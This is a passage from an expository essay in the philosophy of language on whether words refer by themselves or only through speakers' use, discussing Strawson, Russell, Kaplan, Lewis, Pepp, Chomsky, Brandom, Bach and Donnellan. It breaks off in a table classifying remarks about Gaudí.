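# Whether words refer by themselves or only through speakers' use and intention

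## The question and its terms

Reference is the relation between a word, or some other representation, and the thing it is about. Suppose someone knows two men named Boris, a friend and a former Prime Minister of the United Kingdom, and says "Boris likes to party". What makes the remark about one of them and not the other?

The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003), an entry that the philosopher Eliot Michaelson has since rewritten. A puzzled listener would ask "Which Boris do you mean?", and the speaker might reply "The former Prime Minister." The reply seems to settle that the remark was about the politician, and that its truth depends on his habits, not the friend's. It is less clear why. Perhaps it was enough that the speaker had the politician in mind. Perhaps the name already belonged to the politician, and the speaker simply used it. Or perhaps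 the conversation had been about politics all evening, so any competent listener would have taken the name that way. In ordinary talk, the speaker's intention, the name itself and the context usually pick out the same man, so people rarely have to choose between them.

Most of the debate concerns singular terms, which pick out one particular thing if they pick out anything. Names such as "Kyoto" are the standard example, but philosophers also count pronouns ("she"), demonstratives ("that") and words such as "I" and "here".

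### Types, tokens and uses

The word "word" has two senses. Liebesman, in *Types and Tokens*, imagines leaving his daughter a note that reads "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count expression types, which are repeatable items of the language, and four if we count tokens, which are single written or spoken occurrences. The terms go back to the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a page will ordinarily have about twenty occurrences of "the", although English has only one word "the", and that this one word cannot lie on a page or sound in anybody's voice. Some truths hold only of types, such as that "the" is the most commonly used word in English, which is not true of any single patch of ink.

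A use, by contrast, is what a person does with an expression on one occasion. If two people each say "I like to ride my bicycle", they produce two tokens of one sentence type, and each uses it to make a claim about himself. P. F. Strawson's "On Referring" (1950) distinguishes sentences from their uses in this way. According to the teaching notes *Strawson & Donnellan on Referring & Denoting*, he held that a sentence's meaning is something like a set of directions for using it, and that only particular uses of the sentence are true or false.

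With names, it is not obvious what the type is. If two men are called Boris, "Boris" could be one word with two bearers or two words that look and sound alike. David Kaplan argued in 1990 that each man has his own name, and that the two names share only a spelling and a pronunciation. A speaker who says "Boris" utters one of these names, and the speaker's state of mind determines which. François Recanati, and separately Michael Pelczar and Joe Rainsbury, hold that there is a single name "Boris" and that the context of each utterance determines its bearer. The difference matters because on Kaplan's view a name has its bearer before anyone utters it, while on the other view it has only a range of possible bearers until someone uses it.

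### Semantic reference and speaker's reference

Semantic reference is the relation between an expression in a language, taken in a context, and the thing it stands for. Speaker's reference is a speaker's act of using an expression to direct an audience to a thing. Both terms come from Saul Kripke's *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977). He modeled them on Paul Grice's distinction between what words mean and what a speaker means by them. If one burglar tells another, "The cops are around the corner," the words mean that the police are around the corner, but the burglar may well mean that it is time to go, as the notes *Kripke on Donnellan* explain. Kripke extended the distinction from whole remarks to the expressions in them, so that one can ask what a name stands for in the language and, separately, whom the speaker is trying to talk about.

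The phrase "in a context" is there because of words like "I". Kaplan calls the rule for such a word its character, and the rule for "I" is that in any context it stands for whoever is speaking. As a type, "I" stands for nobody in particular. When a man called Nat says "I" and "here" at the American Bar, the words refer to Nat and to the American Bar. Nat could not make "I" refer to Barack Obama by wishing it, or by sincerely believing himself to be Obama. So an expression can have a semantic referent in each context without having the same referent in all of them.

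In the theory of meaning, semantic reference is meant to explain how words contribute to truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) compares the true sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th president of the United States" with the false one produced by replacing "Barack Obama" with "John McCain". The natural explanation is that "Barack Obama" stands for a man who was the 44th president and "John McCain" stands for a man who was not.

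Some philosophers are dissatisfied with the distinction between speaker's reference and semantic reference. Bianchi (2019), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference, and the Gricean project*, calls it "alleged", and Chernyak, in *On Semantic Reference and Speaker's Reference*, thinks it is hard, perhaps impossible, to use it to explain how a token of a name gets its referent. Nearly everyone still states the problem in these two terms, including people who want to get rid of one of them.

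### Definite descriptions and singular propositions

A definite description is a phrase of the form "the F", such as "the former Prime Minister" or "the author of *Middlemarch*". It sets a condition that a thing must meet to be the one described, whereas a name, at least on its face, sets none. Philosophers disagree about whether descriptions refer to anything or only describe.

The difference affects what a sentence says. Philosophers use "proposition" for the information that a sentence expresses, which is true or false and which people can believe or doubt. A singular proposition is about one particular thing itself, rather than about whatever fits some description. If "The Prime Minister likes to party" is a claim about whoever holds the office, its truth would have depended on somebody else's habits had an election gone differently. If "Boris likes to party" expresses a singular proposition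 about the politician, its truth depends on that man's habits even in circumstances where he never went into politics. Each of the two cyclists expresses a singular proposition about himself, so in a strict sense they have said different things, although each has said of the speaker that he likes to ride.

Philosophers have long disputed whether names work this way. Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed in 1961 that names are tags, with no meaning beyond the thing tagged. On this view, a sentence containing a name makes a claim directly about the bearer. Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell thought that a name picks out its bearer through a description in the speaker's mind. One speaker might think of David Cameron as the man who called the Brexit referendum, while Samantha Cameron might think of him as her husband.

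### What a word refers to, and what makes it so

Marcus's proposal that a name is a tag on its bearer does not explain why the name is a tag on that particular bearer. The proposal belongs to semantics, which, as the term is used here, states what the expressions of a language mean or refer to. The unanswered question belongs to metasemantics, which explains what makes an expression have the meaning or referent it has. David Lewis separated the two topics in 1970 and warned that mixing them produces only confusion.

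The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the semanticist to an anthropologist who records which table manners a distant community considers polite or rude. The same anthropologist might later ask how any group comes to have one set of manners rather than another. This separate inquiry, into facts about the group, corresponds to metasemantics. García-Carpintero's *Foundational Semantics I* quotes at length Kaplan's example of the Pig Latin word "ohsnay". It is a semantic fact that the word means snow, but why it means snow is a historical or sociological matter.

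In the Boris example, the semantic claim is that this use of the name refers to the former Prime Minister. The metasemantic question is what makes it refer to him. In a handout, Louis deRosset (2011) likewise asks why a use of "Aristotle" refers to that man and not to his brother or father. deRosset calls whatever attaches the name to the man the "semantic bond".

Michaelson's entry sorts the proposed links between words and their referents into four models. In the first, a word refers to whatever fits a description that the speaker or the community associates with it. The second is the causal theory of reference, on which a name refers to whatever someone first gave it to, through a chain of speakers who pass it on. In the third, a public rule determines the referent from the facts of the situation, as the rule for "I" does. In the fourth, the speaker's intention to refer to a thing makes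 it the referent. These models can overlap, since a theorist might build the speaker's intention into the rule for "that".

The border between semantics and metasemantics is disputed, a difficulty that Salis (2025) calls notorious in *Model-Based Semantics*. García-Carpintero illustrates it with the chains of speakers just mentioned. Kaplan and Robert Stalnaker treat such a chain as part of the explanation of why a name has its referent, and so as metasemantics. Others, including García-Carpintero, treat it as part of the name's meaning, and so as semantics, though both sides can agree about the name's history.

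Externalism is the view that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the history of a name the speaker learned from others. Internalism is the view that meaning depends only on the speaker's mind. It fits best with Noam Chomsky's conception of a language as an internal state of the speaker's mind or brain.

### Four claims about words that refer by themselves

People who argue over whether words refer "intrinsically" may have quite different claims in view. There are at least four:

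- A sound or a shape has its referent by its own nature.
- A word has a referent, through convention or history, before any given use of it.
- Only a word as someone uses it on an occasion has a referent.
- Only speakers refer, and words do so at most in a borrowed sense.

Almost no one defends the claim about nature. German speakers call snow "Schnee" and Pig Latin speakers call it "ohsnay", and neither sound has any natural connection to snow. "Boris" sounds the same whether it refers to the friend or the politician. None of the four models in Michaelson's entry makes reference depend on how a word sounds or looks. When philosophers today say that words themselves refer, they mean that a community's practice has given the words referents. The current dispute is among the other three claims.

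Pepp (2009), in *Semantic Reference Not by Convention?*, describes what she calls the conventional conception, on which a convention determines what an expression refers to, perhaps relative to a context. Here "determines" means "makes it the case", not "helps someone find out". The convention has a history, but on this view, when Pepp says "I", the convention as it now stands makes her the referent, regardless of how she came to utter the word on that occasion.

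Pepp prefers a version of the claim about occasions, which she explains with an analogy to email addresses. A company might have a policy of giving each employee an address in the form firstname.lastname. Anyone who knows the policy and gets a message from theodore.thomas at that company will guess that the address belongs to Theodore Thomas, and will probably be right. But the technician may have made a mistake, and the owner may be Thomas Theodore or Theodora Thomas. The address belongs to that person because of how the technician set it up, and the policy only helps others work out who the owner is. Similarly, Pepp thinks an uttered expression refers to a thing that figures in the history of how that particular utterance came about, and the conventions of the language help listeners work out which thing.

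"History" therefore has two meanings in this literature. It can mean how a word was passed from speaker to speaker in a community long before the present conversation, which is the sense relevant to the claim that words have referents in advance of use. It can also mean the causes of a single utterance, which is how Pepp uses the term.

One can hold that only used words have referents without accepting Pepp's account of what determines their referents. Howard Wettstein and Allyson Mount have each developed the idea that salience in the situation determines the referent, so that "she" refers to whichever woman stands out to the people talking. Other philosophers appeal to the speaker's intention.

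The claim that only speakers refer goes a step further. Its best-known source is Strawson's dictum that referring is something people use expressions to do, which readers interpret in different ways. According to the notes on Strawson and Donnellan, he holds that the *use* of an expression refers or fails to refer, which is the claim about occasions. Another set of notes, *Strawson on Referring*, summarizes his view as "Expressions don't refer: people do". On that reading, it is loose talk to say that "Boris" referred to the politician, because strictly the speaker referred to him by using the name. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, defends a similar view of conversation, on which hearers are only ever concerned with the speaker's reference, either as the speaker presents it or, when the two parties are in conflict, as the hearer perceives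 it.

These claims may be true of some kinds of words and not others. Someone might think that the name "Kyoto" already has a referent before a person uses it, while the word "that" has none until then.

### Which comes first

The underlying question in Michaelson's entry is whether terms refer to things because people use them to do so, or whether people can use them to refer because the terms already do. On the conventional view, an expression refers because of its community's conventions or history, and that is why speakers can refer with it. A speaker who says "Boris likes to party" relies on an existing connection between the name and the politician. On the speaker view, the speaker picks out the politician, and the name refers to him only in the sense that the speaker used it to do so.

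The claim that words have referents before use fits naturally with the conventional view, and the claim that only speakers refer is the bluntest form of the speaker view. The claim that words refer only on occasions of use is compatible with either. If a public rule and the situation together give "she" its referent, the word has no referent until someone utters it, but the speaker still relies on the rule to determine the referent. If the speaker's intention supplies the referent instead, the word refers because of how the speaker uses it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a theory in which only some rules mention intentions combines the two views. On such a theory, people use some words because of what they refer to, while other words refer because of how people use them.

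Even a definition of reference can favor one side. The original 2003 text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defined reference as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to talk about. Michaelson's version defines it as a relation between representational tokens and objects or properties, and does not mention speakers.

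## Arguments about whether words refer apart from their use

### Sounds, marks and conventions

David Lewis's theory of what a language is, set out in *Convention* (1969) and "Languages and Language" (1975), starts from the commonplace that sounds have no natural connection to what they mean. In the abstract, he says, a language is a function that assigns meanings to strings of sounds or marks. Lewis models each meaning as the set of possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) where the string is true. Any pairing of strings with meanings counts as a language. In one possible language "Snow is white" is true just when grass is green, and in another it is true just when Napoleon was short. Those languages exist in the same abstract way that English does, but nobody speaks them. Lewis therefore has to explain what a group of people does to make one particular language its own, a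 question Jackman draws out of his work.

Lewis answers that the group keeps up a convention, meaning a regularity that each member has reason to follow because the others follow it, as with driving on the right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on idiolects (the languages of single speakers) describes this regularity as one of truthfulness and trust. People are truthful in a language if they utter a sentence only when they believe what it means in that language, and trusting if they believe what they hear others say in it. Everyone does both and expects the others to, and this expectation gives each person a reason to continue. Lewis also requires that some other regularity could have served the group equally well. This requirement rules out natural reference from the start, because if only one sound could have meant snow, using that sound would not be a convention.

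Lewis's conventions apply to whole sentences, however, and reference is a matter of words. Speaks (2008), in *Lewis on conventions and meaning*, restates the theory as an analysis of what it is for a sentence to mean something in a population. Roughly, people who utter the sentence ordinarily believe a certain thing, people who hear it ordinarily come to believe the same thing, and everyone knows of this pattern and has reason to continue it. The analysis does not specify what the individual words stand for, and different assignments of referents can give every sentence the same truth conditions. Donald Davidson illustrated this by supposing that each thing has exactly one shadow. If "Boris" stands for Boris's shadow and "is tall" applies to the shadows of tall things, "Boris is tall" is true in exactly the same circumstances as under the usual interpretation.

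Lewis acknowledged this difficulty in 1975. In his terms, a grammar assigns meanings to the parts of sentences, and he saw no promising way to make objective sense of the claim that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language. The conventional view therefore needs a practice that connects this name with this man, in addition to the practice of uttering true sentences and trusting others to do the same.

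Lewis also had to account for sentences that nobody will ever utter, which are nearly all the sentences of English. In *Meaning Without Use* he grants that truthfulness and trust are trivial for these sentences, since a sentence nobody utters is never uttered falsely. A second language could agree with English on every sentence people use and differ on all the others, and people's behavior would fit both. Lewis proposed extending the pattern from the used sentences to the unused ones in the most straightforward way, which seems to be what speakers do. Someone who meets a new sentence containing "Kyoto" takes it to be about Kyoto, and the natural explanation is that the name makes the same contribution there as in the sentences the person already knows. That gives some support to the conventional view, since the name seems to keep its referent in a sentence nobody has used before.

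Hilary Putnam opens *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) with an argument against natural reference. He imagines an ant crawling across a patch of sand and by chance leaving a track that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denies that the ant has depicted Churchill, because it has never seen him or a picture of him and did not intend to draw anybody. So resemblance is not enough for representation, and it isn't necessary either, since the printed name "Winston Churchill" looks nothing like the man. Putnam then supposes that the ant happens to trace the letters of the name instead. He says those marks do not represent Churchill either, although marks of the same shape do when they appear in almost any book.

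Both the conventional view and the speaker view can explain why the ant's marks do not refer to Churchill. A conventional theorist can say that the marks only look like the English name, since they have no connection with the community that uses that name. On the speaker view, the marks refer to nobody because nobody used them to refer. Putnam drew a broader conclusion, arguing that if marks do not represent anything by themselves, neither do the images and words that pass through a person's mind. This creates a difficulty for anyone who explains the reference of words by speakers' intentions, because an intention to talk about Churchill is already about Churchill, and they must also explain how it comes to be about him.

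### Strawson's argument against Russell

"The king of France is bald" is a meaningful sentence, although France has no king. Russell inferred that the meaning of "the king of France" cannot be a man the phrase stands for. He analyzed "The F is G" as the claim that there is exactly one F, and that it is G. On his theory, the phrase does not refer to anyone, even when France has a king, but helps to make a general claim, which is false if there is no king.

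Strawson replied in "On Referring" that Russell had confused what a phrase means with what people use it to mention. Suppose one man said "The king of France is wise" in the reign of Louis XIV, and another said it in the reign of Louis XV. They used the same sentence with the same meaning, but they were talking about different kings, and perhaps only one of them was right. Strawson concluded that the use of a sentence on a particular occasion is true or false, not the sentence itself.

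Strawson then applies the same reasoning to the phrase "the king of France". It meant the same thing in both reigns, but the first man used it to mention Louis XIV and the second used it to mention Louis XV. If its meaning were the person mentioned, the meaning would have changed when Louis XIV died in 1715. Strawson remarks that he can take his handkerchief, but not the meaning of "my handkerchief", out of his pocket. The phrase "the king of France" is still meaningful because its meaning consists of directions for its use, which remained after the French monarchy ended, but a speaker who uses it today to mention somebody will fail.

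Cohen's (2008) lecture notes, *Strawson*, contrast "The whale is a mammal" with "The whale struck the ship". "The whale" picks out a particular animal only in the second sentence, so nothing inherent in the phrase makes it refer to a single thing. Strawson concludes that referring "is something that someone can use an expression to do", not something the expression itself does.

Strawson also disagreed with Russell about what happens when there is no king. He thought that the speaker presupposes that there is one, without asserting it, and that if the presupposition fails the remark is neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, he offered as evidence that we would not always answer such a remark with "That is false"; we might say that the speaker must be under some misapprehension. Later discussion showed how hard it is to settle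 the truth value of such remarks, but Strawson's main objection did not depend on it. Someone who stands in front of the family car and tells the family, "The car will not start," is using "the car" to pick out a car they already know about, not to inform them that there is one.

### Whether the argument supports the speaker view

Russell thought Strawson's argument depended on a badly chosen example. "The present king of France" contains the word "present", which Russell called egocentric because what it picks out depends on the speaker's situation. As Cohen quotes him, Russell claimed that if he had written "in 1905" instead of "present", Strawson's argument would have collapsed. With the date, what the phrase applies to no longer depends on when someone says it.

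Russell (1959), in *My Philosophical Development*, added examples from mathematics, such as "the cube of three is the integer just before the second perfect number." (The numbers are 27 and 28.) Two people who said this in different centuries would be talking about the same numbers. Russell's overall complaint was that Strawson had mistaken two problems, one about descriptions and one about egocentricity, for a single problem. He thought Strawson had solved only the second, and that the solution was already well known.

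Part of Strawson's position survives this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he never meant to offer a complete theory of "the", only to point out uses that Russell's theory does not fit. It is therefore no objection that the theory fits some other uses, and the remark about the car is still a difficulty for Russell. But that defense does not support the claim that expressions never refer. If the argument for that claim starts from the fact that the thing mentioned changes between occasions, it does not apply to "the cube of three", where the thing mentioned is always the same.

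The argument has a more basic weakness, which affects even the phrases that suit it. The two reigns show that the referent of "the king of France" changes between occasions, but the phrase may still have a referent on each occasion. Noon falls at different moments in Kyoto and Lisbon, but the position of the sun determines when it is in each city. Similarly, a rule might assign the phrase to whoever is on the French throne at the time of speaking. Such a rule picks out the same two kings that Strawson's speakers had in mind, so the example doesn't show whether the rule or the speakers' intentions determined the referent. The fact that people use expressions to refer doesn't settle the question either, because the expressions might also refer, just as knives cut bread when people use them to cut it.

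What follows from Strawson's argument depends largely on what he meant by a "use". If uses are tokens, as Cohen takes them to be, then tokens refer, and a conventional theorist can accept this as long as a rule and the situation together determine the referent. The stronger conclusion that only the speaker refers requires another premise, that the speaker's act determines the referent without help from a rule, and the example of the two kings does not establish this premise.

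Cohen's discussion of failed reference suggests that linguistic rules play a large part in reference. He asks why a meaningful sentence should sometimes be neither true nor false, and argues that Strawson's theory works best where the speaker has broken a linguistic rule. Suppose someone points and says "She is on fire" when there is nothing nearby that one could call female, even metaphorically. The speaker has probably misused the word "she", which explains why the remark is neither true nor false. This explanation depends on a rule for "she" that was in force before the speaker used the word.

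Strawson's 1950 argument shows that many phrases have no referent independently of a context, but it does not show that only speakers refer. Kent Bach holds this stronger view on other grounds, arguing that most so-called referring expressions are merely expressions that speakers use to refer.

### Kaplan's rule for "I"

The conventional reply to Strawson is strongest for the word "I". No word varies more from one speaker to the next, and yet its referent hardly seems to be up to the speaker. Kaplan's explanation, in "Demonstratives" (a work that circulated from 1977 and appeared in print in 1989), treats a context as a package of items: an agent, who is normally the speaker, a time, a place and a possible world. A word's character is then a function that takes a context and gives what the word contributes to a claim made in that context. For a context *c*, the simplest rules are:

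- the referent of "I" in *c* is the agent of *c*
- the referent of "here" in *c* is the place of *c*
- the referent of "now" in *c* is the time of *c*

The agent's beliefs and wishes do not come into the first rule, which is why Nat could not make "I" refer to Obama. (Kaplan treated "that" differently, since he thought that a speaker has to supplement it, for example by pointing.)

Kaplan's rules also explain an odd feature of the sentence "I am here now". It seems that anyone who says this speaks truly and can know it without looking around. But what they say is not a necessary truth, since they could have been somewhere else. On his theory, the sentence is true in every context because the agent of a context is always at its place at its time. The speaker still expresses a singular proposition about a particular person, place and time, and that proposition could have been false. A theory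 on which speakers' intentions alone determine reference would need another explanation of why it is so hard to say "I am here now" and be wrong.

Kaplan distinguished a sentence in a context from an utterance of that sentence. Nobody can truly utter "I say nothing", but Kaplan counts the sentence as true in a context whose agent is silent. If he is right, "I" has a referent in that context although nobody there refers to anything. A defender of the speaker view will probably answer that this is an artifact of the theory, and that Kaplan is only specifying whom "I" would refer to if somebody spoke.

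Recorded and written messages are harder for Kaplan's rules to handle. The recording "I am not here now" on an answering machine is usually true, but Kaplan's rules, applied to the moment of recording, make it false. Stefano Predelli argues that the relevant context is the one the speaker intends, in this case the time when the caller hears the message. Eros Corazza, William Fish and Jonathan Gorvett consider a note reading "I am not here today" that someone leaves on an absent colleague's door. Students who read it will take "I" to stand for the colleague, even though somebody else wrote it. The three philosophers think that social convention, not the writer's intention, determines who the agent is in such a setting. So Kaplan's rule that the agent is whoever produces the words is too simple, and philosophers disagree about whether the correction should mention intentions. The rule still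 holds for ordinary conversation, where a speaker can't make "I" stand for anyone else.

### Conventional referents and the danger of a circle

Pepp defines what it is for a word to have a referent by convention in a way that both sides could accept. She points out that a convention always applies to some type of situation. If someone serves you soup, for example, it is conventional to eat it with a spoon. A convention for referring applies when a person is referring to something, so the convention for "I" might be to use "I" if you are referring to yourself. What Pepp calls the conventional referent of an expression is the person or thing that a speaker who followed the convention would refer to.

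This definition largely supports the conventional view, because a word's conventional referent does not depend on what the particular speaker is trying to do. If a confused speaker says "I" and has Obama in mind, the conventional referent is still the speaker, because someone who followed the convention in that position would be referring to himself. But the definition also gives some support to the speaker view, because it explains what words refer to in terms of what speakers would be referring to if they followed the conventions.

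The reduction is circular if we explain speakers' referring in terms of what words refer to. "I" would stand for Nat because a person in his position who followed the convention would be referring to Nat, and that person would be referring to Nat because "I" stands for him. Pepp avoids the circle by saying that the convention presupposes a kind of referring that is not itself conventional. A defender of the reduction could identify this with intending to get an audience to recognize whom one means, or with singling out something one can see. Either would avoid the circle if we can explain it without assuming that public words already refer. Lewis's analysis of sentence meaning has a similar structure. It explains the meaning of sentences by people's beliefs and expectations, so it avoids a circle only if people can have beliefs about the world whose content does not come from those sentences.

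Pepp argues that the need for non-conventional referring counts against the conventional view itself. She starts with Kripke's example of the astronomer Leverrier, who introduced "Neptune" as a name for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus. His stipulation depended on what "Uranus" referred to. If an earlier description gave that name its referent, the words in that description needed referents too, and so on. At some point, some words must have got their referents in another way.

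Perhaps some conventions arise simply from people's use of a name. Pepp imagines a woman who sees a strange-looking person and exclaims "Garsaloosius walks among us", making up the name on the spot. She uses the name without announcing that she is introducing it, and if others copy her, a convention may follow. Pepp argues that the name must already refer on this first use, since a convention of using it for that person could hardly arise from uses in which it referred to nobody. If so, a word can refer before there is any convention for it.

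Pepp considers two replies open to a conventional theorist. The first is that the woman referred to the stranger at first, but the name began to refer only later, when the convention was in place. Pepp objects that "Garsaloosius" is a linguistic expression, not a grunt, and that nobody can use an expression that has no interpretation. The second is that the name refers from the start, at first because of the history of the utterance and later because of the convention. Pepp thinks this view is possible but ad hoc, since it gives one relation two bases. She admits that she has no decisive answer to either reply.

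The first reply seems stronger than Pepp allows. Listeners can understand the exclamation if they can see whom the woman is talking about, and that is enough for them to copy her, whether or not the name has acquired a referent of its own by then. Similarly, the first person to accept a seashell for a fish was not yet using money, though such trades may be how shells became money. Pepp's argument does make it very likely that somebody had to refer to things before there were conventions for doing so. But the conventional view can allow for that as a theory of how people refer with inherited names.

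Kripke's discussion of names shows how much people rely on names they inherit from others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, many people know nothing about Feynman except that he was a physicist, and someone who has only overheard the name may know even less. That person can still ask "Who is Feynman?" and be asking about Feynman. It is hard to see how the person's own mind could supply the referent, since nothing in it distinguishes Feynman from other physicists except the name and its connection with earlier speakers.

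This suggests how the reduction could avoid a circle. Somebody first names a thing, perhaps while looking at it, as when a person decides to call the hedgehog in her garden "Napoleon". The name refers to the hedgehog because of her act. A neighbor who has never seen the animal can then pick up the name and ask how Napoleon is doing. The neighbor refers to the hedgehog because the name already does. Each person's reference depends on something earlier, going back to an act that did not depend on the name. The explanation is therefore not circular, although, as Putnam's remarks about thought suggest, the first act still needs explaining.

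### Chomsky on "London"

All of this assumes that words are related to things, whatever explains the relation. Chomsky doubts that this relation is of any use in the scientific study of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on idiolects, he prefers to study I-languages rather than E-languages, and his targets include Lewis's conventional languages. An I-language is a system in an individual's mind that generates expressions, while an E-language is external, such as a set of sentences or a community's shared practice. For Chomsky, a word's meaning belongs to the internal system, which gives the speaker materials for thinking and talking about the world but does not attach words to objects.

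Chomsky's best-known example, from *New Horizons in the Study of Language and Mind* (2000), is the name "London". Someone might complain that London is so ugly, unhappy and polluted that the government should demolish it and rebuild it a hundred miles up the Thames. Here "ugly" describes the buildings, "unhappy" the people and "polluted" the air, and after the move London would have a new site and new buildings. Chomsky thinks that no object in the world has all these properties, and that speakers don't believe there is one. He says that people do use "London" to talk about the world, but that we should not infer from this that the name stands for some thing.

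He accepts that people refer to things, and he suggests that the everyday notion of referring involves at least four items: a person, an expression, the circumstances and the thing referred to. He adds that this thing need not be a real object. But he rejects the two-place relation between "London" and a city that philosophers put into their theories of meaning. His position is thus close to the speaker view, though his reasons have more to do with the nature of cities and the proper subject of linguistics than with conversation.

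The best objection to Chomsky's London example is that it shows only that cities are unusual objects. A university can be four hundred years old, badly heated and on strike, and it can move to another town, but that doesn't show that universities don't exist. A city may likewise be a complicated social object that has buildings and residents at a given time but is not identical with either. If so, "London" can refer to one. If Chomsky is right that there is no such object, the problem arises for speakers as much as for words, because we then have to ask what Londoners are referring to when they talk about London.

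The objection does not prove that linguists need reference. They may well be able to explain much of grammar, and the many ways people can use "London", by studying the internal system alone. But "London is north of Brighton" is true and "Paris is north of Brighton" is false, at least partly because of where London and Paris are. An internalist theory that describes only what goes on in the speaker's mind does not explain this difference, even if it explains how the speaker understands both sentences.

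### Brandom on "refers"

In "Reference Explained Away" (1984), Robert Brandom asks how people use the word "refers". He thinks that phrases containing it are complicated pronouns that depend on other words, as "he" depends on "a stranger" in "A stranger came in. He sat down". Linguists call this dependence anaphora.

*Anaphoric Deflationism and Theories of Meaning* explains the idea with the sentence "What you referred to as 'that cat' was actually a fox." The opening phrase inherits its meaning from the other person's earlier words "that cat", much as "it" would in the reply "It was actually a fox." The longer phrase makes clear which words the speaker is picking up, and it lets the speaker do so without agreeing that the animal was a cat. On this account, the phrase is still a way of talking about the animal, and the sentence does not assert a relation between the animal and some words.

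Brandom can treat philosophers' claims in the same way. To say that "Boris" refers to the former Prime Minister is to say that the one referred to as "Boris" is the former Prime Minister. Since "the one referred to as 'Boris'" works as a pronoun for "Boris", this amounts to saying that Boris is the former Prime Minister, which is a claim about a man. If every use of "refers" works like this, our talk of reference does not describe a relation, and the dispute about whether words or speakers stand in that relation is misconceived. This objection applies to the speaker view as well as the conventional view, since "what you referred to" gets the same analysis as "what the name refers to".

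The main difficulty is explaining how the chain begins. "It" goes back to "that cat", but the person who first said "that cat" was looking at something in the garden, not picking up anyone's earlier words. Tracing the pronouns back shows that they are all about the same thing, but not why that thing was a fox rather than the bush next to it. The first remark seems to have been connected to the animal already, whether by the speaker's gaze, his intention or the rules for "that".

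In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Brandom answers that pointing words themselves depend on anaphora. If nobody could go on to say "it" or "the same animal", an utterance of "that" would contribute nothing to a conversation, since no one could draw conclusions from it or disagree with it. He may be right, but this only gives a condition the first remark has to meet to be any use, and doesn't explain why the remark was about the fox. To explain that, Brandom relies on people's trained ability to respond to their surroundings with suitable reports, and critics have complained that reference comes back into his account at points like this one. His analysis may be correct about the English word "refers" and still leave that question open.

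## Referring, alluding and describing

Brandom's analysis leaves open what the person who first said "that cat" was doing with the words. Kent Bach gives a definite answer, using "refer" more narrowly than people ordinarily do. He has some sympathy for Strawson's dictum that expressions do not refer, though he thinks Strawson argued for it badly. At the start of "On Referring and Not Referring" (2008), Bach suggests that Strawson might have compared "referring expression" with "eating utensil" and "dining room", since utensils don't eat and dining rooms don't dine.

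For Bach, speaker's reference relates a speaker, an expression, an audience and a referent. Allan, in *Referring to ‘what counts as the referent’*, quotes him as saying that "you use an expression to refer someone to something". This is the sense in which a doctor refers a patient to a specialist. A doctor who merely thinks of a specialist, or who tells the patient that some specialist or other could help, has not referred the patient to anyone. Similarly, on Bach's account, a speaker can have a thing in mind, or say something that is true because of it, without referring anyone to it.

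Bach also holds that a speaker refers to a thing only if they express a singular proposition about it. Someone who says "A great architect designed this church" with Antoni Gaudí in mind at most alludes to Gaudí. Someone who talks about whoever designed the church, with nobody particular in mind, singles the architect out by describing him. In a sentence that Allan quotes, Bach denies that either speaker refers to the architect, because neither expresses a singular proposition about him.

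In *Referentially Used Descriptions*, Bach (2007) accepts Russell's analysis of definite descriptions, so he takes the words "The architect of this church is a genius" to express only a general claim that doesn't specify who the architect is.

### Donnellan's two uses of a description

The line between referring and describing follows Donnellan's (1966) distinction, in *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, between two uses of phrases such as "Smith's murderer". Suppose a man finds Smith brutally killed and, with no idea who did it, exclaims, "Smith's murderer is insane." His remark is about whoever murdered Smith, and Donnellan calls this the attributive use. Later, Jones is on trial for the murder, and a woman in court who is discussing his odd behavior says the same sentence. She is referring to Jones, and Donnellan calls this the referential use. She uses the description to get people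 to think of Jones, and his name would have done just as well.

To tell the uses apart, Donnellan supposes that nobody fits the description, perhaps because Smith killed himself. The man who found the body has then not called anyone insane, but the woman in court has still called Jones insane, and Jones could reasonably complain. The two speakers also make different assumptions. A listener who believes that nobody murdered Smith could accuse the man only of wrongly assuming that there was a murderer, but could accuse the woman of also wrongly assuming that it was Jones.

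A speaker can use a description attributively even when she has a firm opinion about who fits it. In Donnellan's example, everyone in court believes Jones guilty, including the woman, but she defends her remark without mentioning his behavior. She argues that anyone who killed poor Smith in such a horrible way must be insane. If the murderer turns out to be somebody else, and he is insane, she can claim to have been right. Donnellan says that the speaker's intention on the occasion decides whether the use is attributive or referential.

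He also distinguishes referring from what Russell called denoting. A description denotes a thing if that thing alone fits it. Suppose someone predicted in 1960 that the Republican candidate for president in 1964 would be a conservative. The description denotes Barry Goldwater, who became the nominee, but Donnellan thinks it would be odd to say that the speaker had unknowingly referred to Goldwater or talked about him.

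Donnellan's referential use therefore corresponds to Bach's referring, and Donnellan's attributive use to Bach's singling out by description. For Bach, the difference is between asserting a singular proposition and asserting a general one. He notes that Donnellan was willing to call the attributive use reference "in a very weak sense". Alluding has no counterpart in Donnellan's distinction, which covers only definite descriptions.

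The distinction is also a problem for Strawson's view. As Donnellan reads him, Strawson denied that a phrase has a referent when nobody is using it, but could still say that its function is to refer, much as the function of a hammer in a drawer is to drive nails. Donnellan thinks even this is too strong for descriptions, because the sentence "Smith's murderer is insane" does not by itself determine which of the two functions its description has. He also finds no ambiguity in the sentence's grammar or words, although he admits that this is an intuition and that he has no argument for it.

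### Five remarks about one architect

Suppose two friends, Núria and Pau, are standing outside the Sagrada Família, Gaudí's unfinished church in Barcelona, in 1920. Gaudí is by the door, correcting a mason's work. The table below classifies five remarks Núria might make by two questions. The first is whom Pau has to think of, and recognize that Núria means him to think of, to understand her. The second is whose talents make the remark true or false, which shows whether she has expressed a singular proposition about Gaudí.

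| Núria's remark | Circumstances | Whom must Pau think of? | Whose talents matter? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Gaudí is a genius." | Both of them know who Gaudí is. | Gaudí | Gaudí's | Referring, with a name |
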